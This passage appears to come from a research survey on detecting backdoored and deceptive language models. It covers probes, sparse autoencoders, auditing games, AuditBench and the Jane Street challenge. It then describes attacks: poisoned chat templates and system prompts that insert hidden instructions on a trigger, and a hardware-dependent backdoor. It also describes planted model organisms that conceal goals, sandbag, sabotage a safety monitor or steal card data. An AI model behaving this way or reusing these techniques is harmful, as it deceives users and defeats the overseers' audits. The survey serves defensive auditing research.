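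This method ranks groups of prompts but doesn't establish whether a model has a trigger. Some group will come first even for a clean model, and a person has to work out why. The test somewhat favored the method because the prompt pool included a few groups that Haselhorst and colleagues had specified by hand to be close to the triggers.

If the trigger is an arbitrary string, there may be no related prompts to find. For two models with such triggers, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks. This suggests that someone has tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't help identify the strings.

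The results also depend on the reference model. When the team replaced the Qwen reference for two Qwen suspects with a Llama model, the ranking score fell from about 0.74 to about 0.40. If the public model already contained the same hidden rule, both models would behave the same way on the trigger, and the score would not help detect it.

The team also tried to build versions of the Harry Potter backdoor that the comparison would not detect. Every version fired on fewer than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, which is encouraging, but they tried this with only one backdoor.

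They used the same model to check the premise of the haystack scanner. They let it write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, was related to the planted behavior. This was plain sampling, without the scanner's 510 settings or its search for recurring fragments, so it did not test the full scanner. The result is still far from Microsoft's, and the training data probably explains much of the difference. Only about 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half for Microsoft's hostile-sentence models. The trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so there was no fixed phrase to memorize.

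The two approaches may work better together. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 texts by comparing activations, the Harry Potter question came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

### Features that recognize a trigger and features that control it

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to break a model's activations down into simpler parts. It rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

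$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

The result $\hat{x}$ approximates the original vector, $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $h_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. For any token, nearly all $h_j$ are zero. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as French text.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) applied this to Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers had planted harmless triggers during training. One fixed phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another in German. The team looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. In the versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, it found features that separated triggered prompts from the others well, and the best in the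 larger model did so almost perfectly.

The team then changed the features to test their effects. In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the output of the attention mechanism detected the French trigger perfectly. But strengthening it in prompts without the trigger produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features there did not suppress the backdoor.

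The features that controlled the behavior were in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Removing selected features cut the rate of French continuations on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Strengthening one of them produced French on 89% of prompts without the trigger. For German, removing features cut the rate from 92% to zero, but strengthening them in the same set of runs never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the training data.

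Deleting the feature that best recognizes a backdoor's trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working. The feature could still be used to flag inputs that contain the trigger.

These experiments all started with triggers the team already knew. To imitate an audit without that knowledge, Antoun and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on text from which they had removed the triggers. Some features still recognized the French and German triggers fairly well. However, the team used triggered prompts to pick those features out from thousands of others, and a real auditor wouldn't have such prompts. Scale is another obstacle, since the team could not get its sparse autoencoders to train reliably on the 24-billion-parameter version.

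### What an auditor needs for each method

All four methods require access to the inside of the model, which customers of a hosted model usually lack.

| Method | Access | Clean reference model? | Suitable triggers | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | No | Ones that make the model's activations resemble those for misbehavior | Generic question pairs; the trigger must appear in a prompt | An alarm for one prompt |
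| Haystack scanner | Model files | No | Fixed phrases that the model has memorized | A few ordinary prompts and a test for the bad behavior | Candidate triggers |
| Activation-matched finetuning | Activations | Yes, preferably from the same family | Topics or attitudes with related prompts | About 10,000 ordinary prompts and a broad pool of test prompts | A ranking of suspicious topics |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | No | Phrases that the auditor already knows | A large text collection, plus prompts with and without the trigger | Features that recognize or control the behavior |

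### The Jane Street challenge

The research teams in these experiments mostly knew the triggers they were looking for. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle for people who didn't know the triggers. It had planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and in a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. Entrants could download all the weights, and for the large models they could also send prompts and read activations over the internet. The original DeepSeek-V3 is public, so they could compare the large models with a version without the planted backdoors.

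*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports the results that Jane Street announced in May. Of about 100 entrants, roughly 15 found the warm-up backdoor and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody identified the backdoors in the other two large models. Many entrants had little time or computing power, so a well-funded laboratory might have done better. But success rates were much lower than in the research papers, even though entrants could use any method.

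The first 15 digits of pi made the warm-up model write out the golden ratio in words. The trigger in the first large model was a starting grid for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The model then worked out the next grid.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by one of a pair of entrants, describes how they solved most of the warm-up by exaggerating the difference between the suspect and the original model:

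$$W_{\alpha} = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

$W$ stands for the weights, and $\alpha = 1$ reproduces the suspect model. When the pair raised $\alpha$ further, the model began to write out the golden ratio from an empty prompt. This revealed the hidden behavior without the trigger. They then used an automated search that changes a prompt token by token to make a chosen output more likely. The search found phrases containing "pi". *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the backdoor often fired at any mention of pi, so they didn't need the exact digits. Jane Street had intended a narrower trigger.

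The pair had less success with the published methods. They adapted the haystack scanner's search for recurring fragments to the warm-up model, but none of the candidates produced anything unusual. When they tried a probe like Anthropic's, harmless odd strings scored about as high as real triggers. They suspect that such backdoors don't produce the internal signs of misbehavior that the probe relies on. That seems plausible, since reciting the golden ratio is harmless.

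Kruger submitted answers for all three large models in March and wrote after the announcement, "I was wrong, on all three." For the first model, Kruger had used one of the winning approaches, which extracts the main directions from the weight difference and lists the tokens closest to them. The list contained many dots and capital Os, the symbols that make up the Game of Life grid. Kruger dismissed them as noise and followed up the word "October" instead, which led Kruger to guess a date trigger much like the one in *Sleeper Agents*.

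Other entrants found real changes in behavior that were unrelated to the planted backdoors. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a system prompt giving the year as 2025 made the first large model write code that checked passwords in plain text, while without a system prompt it used a safer method. A system prompt consisting only of "Hello." had the same effect, as did several other years, though not 2026, so the change was not specific to 2025 even though it looked just like a sleeper agent.

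Checking against the original model rules out only some of these false leads. The pair who solved the warm-up found strings that made each large model repeat a certain word endlessly. Their search found no reliable equivalent in the original DeepSeek-V3, but their answer for the first model was still wrong. Training a backdoor into a model can have side effects, which an auditor may mistake for the backdoor.

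## Blind audits of models with planted behavior

Jane Street's puzzle closely resembled what researchers call an auditing game. In this game, a red team trains a model organism, which is a model with a deliberately planted hidden behavior. A blue team that doesn't know the behavior tries to describe it with limited time and tools. The red team can score the description because it knows what it planted, whereas nobody can score an audit of an ordinary model this way. Researchers can also give investigators different kinds of access and compare how well they do.

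### The first auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the first of these games in March 2025. Their red team trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, which grade answers during training. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how the team invented 52 biases of reward models and taught Claude about them. One was that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. In effect, each bias gave Claude a conditional rule, such as adding chocolate when the user asks for a recipe. The team then trained the model to conceal its objective when questioned.

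Three of the four teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth could only send prompts through the API and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

This doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the three successful teams also had the data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on the data. That is plausible because the training documents described the biases in plain language.

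One technique in the auditing game was to make the model write the user's next message. The red team had trained Claude to keep the secret when speaking as the assistant, but not when imitating a user. Marks told VentureBeat that the imitated user would sometimes reveal everything. The original team got information about the biases from 1.2% of these samples, and from 11.4% of samples in which the model continued a third-person text about the assistant.

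Those two figures come from *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which later rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, a public model with 70 billion parameters. After the team trained its copy to resist confessing, both tricks almost always failed. The team learned more from a sparse autoencoder. One of its features became active where the copy applied a bias, for example when it added a film recommendation to an answer, and also on the documents that described the biases. But this feature also responds to chemistry terms and other technical text, and the team already knew what it was looking for. The team ran no new auditing game, so nobody knows whether a blind team would have noticed the feature.

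Games with human players are hard to repeat, because players who know the answer can't play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents AI agents that can replay the first game many times. An agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools won 13% of the time. Agents tended to stick with an early guess, so the team ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning. The rates may be somewhat too high, because Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them.

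### AuditBench

A single model with one planted behavior is a narrow basis for comparing audit tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models built from Llama 3.3, four for each of 14 behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another favors Russia's interests, but only in policy discussions.

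The team planted each behavior in two ways. It trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. It trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which researchers had observed the behavior.

When questioned, the document-trained models at first confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement of the benchmark. The team therefore trained every model against confessing, again in two ways. Supervised finetuning used only cleaned-up answers, while KTO also penalized the original confessions. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

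The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of about 11,600 audits. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if another model judged any of them correct. This scoring is generous, since in a real audit somebody would have to check all ten.

Three of the tools came in a version with scaffolding, meaning a helper model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results.

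| Tool added to plain chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent writes messages and system prompts | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The model continues many pieces of text outside any chat | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling with a helper | The model writes users' messages in many settings | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The model continues many answers whose first words the helper wrote | 51.6% |
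| The same three without a helper | The agent has to write each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads summaries of conversations that an automated tester held with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool pushes the model's activations toward those of honest answers | 22.3% |

Text completion ranked first largely because it succeeded in more than 80% of audits of the document-trained models. A model trained on 40,000 documents about a behavior readily writes similar text, much like the leaked training examples that Microsoft's scanner relies on. Conversation-trained models with KTO were the hardest to audit. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than plain chat on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

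The benchmark included five white-box tools: two kinds of steering; sparse autoencoders; the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last; and activation oracles, which are models that describe activations in words. On the document-trained models that had supervised finetuning against confessing, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. That gain may be slightly overstated, because the team had tuned its tools on six of the 14 models in that group. The tools made almost no difference on the matching conversation-trained models, and they lowered the success rate on the KTO models by almost 4 percentage points.

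The model that flatters Anthropic's researchers is the most instructive case for hidden triggers. Plain chat rarely exposed the flattery, and none of the white-box tools helped. User-turn sampling, which makes the model write users' messages, was used with a helper and exposed the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations. Both versions had undergone supervised finetuning against confessing. The model often invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated people from different laboratories.

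### Evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and had another model judge whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behavior. Several tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the audits where the agent had text completion without a helper, it never used the tool. With this setup, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on document-trained behaviors that the helper version reliably exposed.

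Some tools also distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as an agent with plain chat. In half of these audits, it tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with plain chat almost never raised. Honesty steering made models claim misbehavior they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false leads.

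Even good evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

The success rates therefore partly measure how easily Claude Haiku 4.5 could use each tool. Haiku is a small model from October 2025, and a stronger agent would probably get more from the same evidence.

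### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor read answers from a Llama model that hadn't been trained to have a quirk, and either described a hidden quirk or reported none. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor correctly reported no quirk in only 8% of attempts, even after reading 50 answers. With two other prompts, it was right about half the time. Its typical mistake was to report a goal of maximizing user engagement, which is vague enough to fit most models.

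Some games include models without planted behavior for this reason. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is about models that deliberately do badly on tests unless the prompt contains a password. In a trial round, the blue team had 40 person-hours to judge five models, two of which were sandbagging. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models in that study.

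Auditing went better in a game at Anthropic, where the targets were easier to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two benign ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. The saboteurs mostly behaved normally on unrelated tasks, but the team hadn't trained them to hide the sabotage from auditors. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who reviews such results in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to go through them and judged all five models correctly.

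The automated reports and average scores alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Conversations with the other two contained clear evidence, including statements of intent to sabotage, but summaries and averages over thousands of conversations obscured it. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Reading individual conversations matters a lot for rare triggers, because a behavior that appears in a handful of conversations hardly changes an average.

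### A model loyal to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a behavior with a much narrower trigger in three Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help a particular politician, the model encouraged the user, even toward violence. The training data included many near misses in which the model refused, such as requests from milder supporters of the same politician and from extreme supporters of other ones.

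In new conversations that met both conditions, the behavior appeared about 70% of the time. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations about the correct politician but without extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five sets of fixed black-box prompts, including direct questions, prefilled answers and user-turn sampling. They varied how much the auditor knew in advance:

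- Auditors who knew only that the model might have a hidden objective, or a secret loyalty, detected nothing.
- Auditors who also knew what kind of user activated the loyalty still detected nothing.
- Auditors who knew the politician but not the activating condition succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model and the technique.

Each technique had only 30 attempts per model and level of knowledge, so any single zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. But the result was zero for every technique and model.

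Knowing the activating condition didn't help with the fixed prompts, because most of them asked the model about its loyalty, which it was unlikely to reveal. To see the behavior itself, a tester has to play an extreme supporter of the politician the model is loyal to. Petri can play such roles, but it activated the loyalty only when it was given both the politician and the condition.

An auditor could instead try every plausible combination of politician and condition. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 conversations for each combination and consider a broad search too expensive. But if the auditor knows the condition, testing 200 politicians takes 4,000 conversations, which a large laboratory can probably afford. If the condition is also unknown, the auditor would have to repeat those 4,000 conversations for each plausible condition.

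The auditor would also need a clean model for comparison. When Petri was given both parts, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models, but the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations even without the training.

Checking the training data was more productive. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random samples from each mix for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five highest-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of three was. These counts are small, but a single correct warning can be enough to start an investigation.

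The loyalty probably made this check easier than usual, because a training conversation that encourages political violence is alarming by itself, while one that recommends a particular hotel chain would look harmless. The check also requires the training data, which usually only the developer has.

A simple backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 to reach 70%. Someone who wants a subtle trigger may therefore need more training examples, which would give a data check more to find.

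Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods, and they suggest that probes like Anthropic's might succeed where their prompts failed.

### When looking inside the model helps

If an auditor does better with a white-box tool, the tool may have revealed something that questioning couldn't, or the auditor may simply have asked poor questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a benchmark to separate the two. They start from a bound on how much a tool can add:

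$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

$\mathrm{Acc}^{*}$ is the best possible accuracy in predicting the model's answer $Y$ to a new input $X$. The auditor has a record $D$ of earlier inputs and answers, the model's own explanation $V$, and perhaps the tool's output $W$. The term $I$ measures how much information $W$ adds about $Y$ when the auditor already has $X$, $D$ and $V$. If the model explains its rule truthfully and completely, $I$ is close to zero and no tool can add much.

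The team trained 720 models, each with 2 billion parameters, to use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car with certain features. Each rule used one to four of the ten facts in the input. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to explain it falsely, and a third learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions by each model and predicted others. The table gives the agent's accuracy in percent.

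| What the agent received | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Also the model's explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Also relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Also the logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were true and backfired when they were false. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision, helped in all three cases. Its scores depended mostly on whether a fact was part of the rule. Logit lens scores depended mainly on which fact was being scored. They gave almost no sign of which facts mattered, and neither did the sparse autoencoders. Similarly, Antoun and colleagues found that the feature that best detected a trigger wasn't the one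 that controlled the behavior.

The gains were small, and every method scored only 57% to 61% on four-part rules. Pando's rules also apply to every input, so the benchmark tests whether an auditor can work out a rule from examples. It doesn't test whether the auditor can find a rare trigger.

Zhong and colleagues put the rules into the weights because a tool could have succeeded by reading a rule in the prompt. All the other studies in this section also put the behavior in the weights. Success rates such as AuditBench's 58% therefore don't measure how well auditors find rules in system prompts, retrieved documents, tool definitions or agent memory. AuditBench's agent talked to each model under a short standard system prompt, without any customer's documents or saved notes.

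### Do planted behaviors resemble natural ones?

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit. Narrow finetuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal workings, while a behavior that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out.

Planting a behavior can also damage a model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of Pando's models with the same rules but a different method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The originals had scored only about 86% as high as the model they started from on a test of general chat quality, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from that model's. Retraining repaired much of this damage.

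The damage may have made questioning look less useful in Pando than it would be on a realistic model. In one example, an original model trained to answer only "yes" or "no" gave no explanation when asked for one, while the retrained version did. The logit lens also improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so the damage may explain some of its poor results.

Wang and colleagues then planted more realistic behaviors in a model with 8 billion parameters: medical biases, such as choosing lower drug doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor started with ten cases in which the bias had affected the answer, so it didn't have to find the trigger from scratch. Across 163 models, it did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. When the auditor could only question a model, its success closely tracked how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. All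 three white-box tools improved results for race, but honesty steering made them worse for age.

Greater realism didn't make audits consistently harder or easier. Among the models with the race bias, those that kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias in both their reasoning and a readout of their activations. Among those with a gender bias, the models that kept more of their chat quality revealed less in their activations. These are only correlations, and they don't show whether natural hidden behaviors would be easier to find than planted ones.

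## Experiments with identical weights: system prompts, chat templates and hardware

Some experiments, unlike the auditing games, run the same weights twice and change only the system prompt, chat template or hardware. A check that only inspects or compares weights gives the same result both times, even though one of the two systems misbehaves.

### A condition in the chat template

A chat template, which joins the messages of a conversation into one text and marks who wrote each one, often contains conditions for harmless reasons, for example to add instructions about tools only if the user has connected some. Fogel and colleagues added one more condition, in fewer than ten lines of code:

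$$C'(m) = \begin{cases} \text{prepend}(\pi,\ C(m)) & \text{if } \tau \text{ occurs in } m_u \\ C(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is the original template, $C'$ the altered one, $m$ the conversation, $m_u$ the user's latest message and $\tau$ the trigger phrase. If the phrase occurs, the template places a hidden instruction $\pi$ before everything else, including the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, the model receives exactly the text the original template would have produced, so its ordinary behavior doesn't change. Training a rule into the weights can change that behavior, as some entrants in the Jane Street challenge found.

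The team tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the trigger phrase. The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no trigger, and 15% with the altered template and the trigger. In the other two conditions, average accuracy was within about 2 percentage points of the original 90%. The trigger phrase probably caused that small difference by slightly changing the question, since the altered template does nothing without it.

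The wrong answers were fluent. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him to become, a model said a doctor. The correct answer was a priest, but users who didn't know that would have had no reason to doubt the model's answer.

The largest Llama model fell from 97% to 0.2%, while a small Qwen3 model fell only from 90% to 68%. Fogel and colleagues think models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit this way, though they haven't shown that this is the cause. With a different hidden instruction, models inserted a chosen web link in about 90% of triggered answers and in none of the others. Three of the models also ran on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model file. Results differed by less than 5% on average, as one would expect, because every engine runs the template before the model starts.

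The same method works on agents. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while an attacker tries to redirect them. With the altered template and the trigger, two models carried out the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of tasks, and a third, Qwen3-8B, in 19%. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. AgentDojo's defense marks text from outside sources so that the model treats it as data. It made no difference, because the hidden instruction reaches the model as a system message. On a second benchmark, one defense cut the attack's success rate for one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all of its ordinary tasks.

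Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before acting, and whenever the attack succeeded, that reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction. Someone reading the reasoning could have caught the attack, but only after the trigger had arrived.

A trigger can come from something other than the user. In a small demonstration with a web-browsing agent, the trigger was a checkout form. In all four runs that reached a checkout, the agent sent the fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three runs that never reached one, it sent nothing, so a tester who only asked this agent to compare products would have found nothing wrong.

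### Checking a template

An auditor can find the exact trigger by reading a template, whereas the trigger is the hardest thing to recover from weights. There are also few templates to read. In April 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format that packs weights and template into one file. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them. A platform could probably have people review all of them once and then only new ones, which would take far less work than auditing the weights of every model.

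The site's security scans look for malware and unsafe file formats, so they did not flag a test file whose altered template contained only ordinary template code. When Fogel's team reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for the models they download. Attackers have since used the method. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models whose attacks used altered templates.

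As their main check, Fogel and colleagues propose comparing the template in a downloaded file with the one in the publisher's original repository. Their tool compares the hashes of the two templates and, if they differ, shows the changes line by line, which makes an added condition easy to spot.

However, many differences are legitimate, because companies edit templates to build in their own instructions, change the role markers or add safety rules. Fogel and colleagues wrote protective templates that made models refuse more malicious requests, and their own check would flag those too. They conclude that the comparison would produce too many false alarms to be practical at scale.

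This objection is stronger for a platform with thousands of customized templates than for a company that runs one model. The company can read the differences once, approve the template and store its hash. After that, any change it didn't make is a reason to investigate.

The team suggests that platforms scan templates for three features that appear together: a loop over the messages, a test of the user's words against a fixed phrase, and an added system instruction that depends on the result. Each is common in harmless templates, but the combination is unusual. Such a scan would have flagged both poisoned files that the team examined. An attacker who expects the scan can disguise the code, but a human reviewer might well find disguised code in a formatting program suspicious.

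### Conditional rules in system prompts

A template can insert a system instruction on cue, but an attacker who can edit the system prompt doesn't need the template. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, define this attack for a model $M$ that nobody has altered. The attacker replaces the true system prompt $s^t$ with a poisoned one $s^p$ such that

$$f_M(s^p, x) \neq f_M(s^t, x) \quad \text{for all } x \in X$$

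where $f_M$ is the model's response and $X$ is some set of user messages. The definition is very broad, since a harmless edit that changes a few answers also satisfies it. The prompt has a hidden trigger if $X$ is narrow, for example if it contains only questions about one product or one election.

The operator can write such a rule, and so can anyone else who gains access to the prompt, as happened with xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025. According to Guo and Cai, an outsider can exploit a flaw in the application or in a software library it uses, intercept the traffic between the application and the model, or publish an application that already contains the poisoned prompt and wait for people to install it.

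In experiments with GPT and DeepSeek models, plain instructions to skew the results worked on every task. Wrong examples in the system prompt also worked, but mainly on messages that resembled the examples. The resemblance acts as a trigger, even though the prompt contains no sentence beginning with "if". Examples with faulty reasoning worked less well on reasoning models, especially a smaller one. The study rates each attack only as highly, partly or not effective, and does not test any way to detect them.

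A reviewer can easily spot plain instructions. Pham and Le (2025), in *PARASITE*, asked whether a system prompt, such as a ready-made one downloaded from an online marketplace, could contain a rule that a reader would not recognize. Their program searches for a prompt that makes a model answer one chosen question wrongly and other questions normally, but contains no sentence resembling the chosen question. They tested each prompt on 100 new phrasings of that question and on 1,000 unrelated questions.

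The table gives the F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Unrelated questions | Chosen question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 64 | 33 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 67 | 33 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | 44 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 50 | 35 |

The rule is real but not very precise, and the attacker gives up some reliability to make it hard to read. Pham and Le acknowledge that two of the models, the larger Llama and Qwen, also lost about 20 points on unrelated questions. An operator who compared the downloaded prompt with a simple one on a few hundred ordinary questions would probably notice a loss that large.

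Pham and Le tried automatic filters that detect unnatural wording or correct typos, but these can't separate malicious prompts from careless ones because real system prompts contain so many small mistakes. Replacing the downloaded prompt with one written in-house would remove the rule without anyone having to find it.

### Recovering a prompt that nobody will show

If the operator doesn't disclose the system prompt, an auditor can ask the model to repeat it. Security engineers generally treat this request as an attack. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents software that runs every incoming message through a classifier trained to recognize attempts to extract hidden instructions. The classifier would have little basis for distinguishing an auditor's request from an attacker's.

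Even if nothing blocks the question, the model's answer is weak evidence. The prompt may tell the model to deny having such a rule, or the model may leave out part of the prompt, and the auditor has no original to compare the answer with. Asking is even less useful when the rule is in a chat template. The template adds the hidden instruction to the model's input only when the trigger arrives, so before then even an honest model couldn't report it.

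Activations may reveal more than answers do. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained an interpreter that reads the activations from the last 128 tokens of a model's answer and lists the instructions the model had received. The interpreter is an adapted copy of the same model, and it doesn't see the prompt. The second stage of its training used the reward

$$r = \mathrm{Cvg} - 0.4\,\mathrm{Hall} - P_{\text{len}}$$

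where $\mathrm{Cvg}$ is the share of the real instructions that appear in the list, $\mathrm{Hall}$ is the share of listed instructions with no basis, and $P_{\text{len}}$ penalizes lists that are much too long or too short. Missing an instruction costs more than inventing one, because an auditor can check an invented instruction but has no way of noticing a missing one.

The team tested PRISM on Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. In 250 of the test prompts, the model had a harmless-looking role, a covert goal and orders to conceal that goal. Another 250 contained an instruction injected into content such as an email or a web page. The table shows how often each method recovered the covert goal or the injected instruction.

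| Method | What it reads | Covert goals | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Activations | 84.4% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Only the text of the answer | 55.6% | 53.6% |
| Activation Oracles | Activations | 43.6% | 46.0% |
| LatentQA | Activations | 36.8% | 34.4% |

GPT-5.5 did fairly well without access to the model's internals because the team had kept only cases in which the model obeyed the hidden instruction, so the model's answers often contained traces of it. Auditors care most about conditional rules whose triggers haven't appeared yet, and those would leave no such traces.

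Two further results suggest that activations could still help in that case. When the team stopped the answer's tokens from drawing on the prompt while recording the activations, PRISM recovered 33% of all the instructions in the covert-goal prompts, down from 65%. Part of its information must come from the prompt rather than the answer. PRISM also recovered 87% of the adversarial instructions in a set of 300 prompts that the model nearly always refused, which shows that it can recover instructions the model didn't follow. But refusing an instruction isn't the same as waiting for a condition, so a direct test would need system prompts with inactive triggers.

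On average, only 2% of the instructions PRISM listed had no basis. This figure may be too low, because the scoring accepted anything the answer supported, including good guesses. The three models tested had only 8 to 9 billion parameters, and the main test prompts were about 1,000 tokens long. Gressel and colleagues warn that performance can fall when the input is longer and the relevant instruction is further back, which is normal for an agent. They also point out that the same tool could extract confidential prompts. Companies may therefore be reluctant to give outsiders the activations it needs.

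### The same weights on two machines

An audit of the weights can miss even a rule inside them if the rule takes effect only on certain hardware. In a demonstration described in CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026), a security company's team typed the same greeting into Codex twice, using a Qwen model in place of OpenAI's. Codex opened the Calculator app when the model ran on an Apple Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an NVIDIA A100, a processor common in data centers. The weight files on the two machines had identical hashes, and the model contained no check of the device's name.

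The cause was a difference in how the machines handle extremely small numbers. CertiK doubled 4,096 numbers of size $2^{-130}$ on each machine. Every time, the A100 gave the correct result, $2^{-129}$, and the Mac gave zero. The team had trained the model to request the Calculator, then trained a component to suppress that request. The component depended on such tiny values, which became zero on the Mac, so the suppression failed and the request went through. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) adds that the technique can also make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

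An auditor with an A100 could have tested this model with any number of prompts and recorded its activations without seeing the Calculator open. The trigger rate $p$ in the earlier formula is zero on that machine. A comparison with Alibaba's original weights would show only that somebody had changed them. CertiK advises auditors to test a model on the hardware that will run it.

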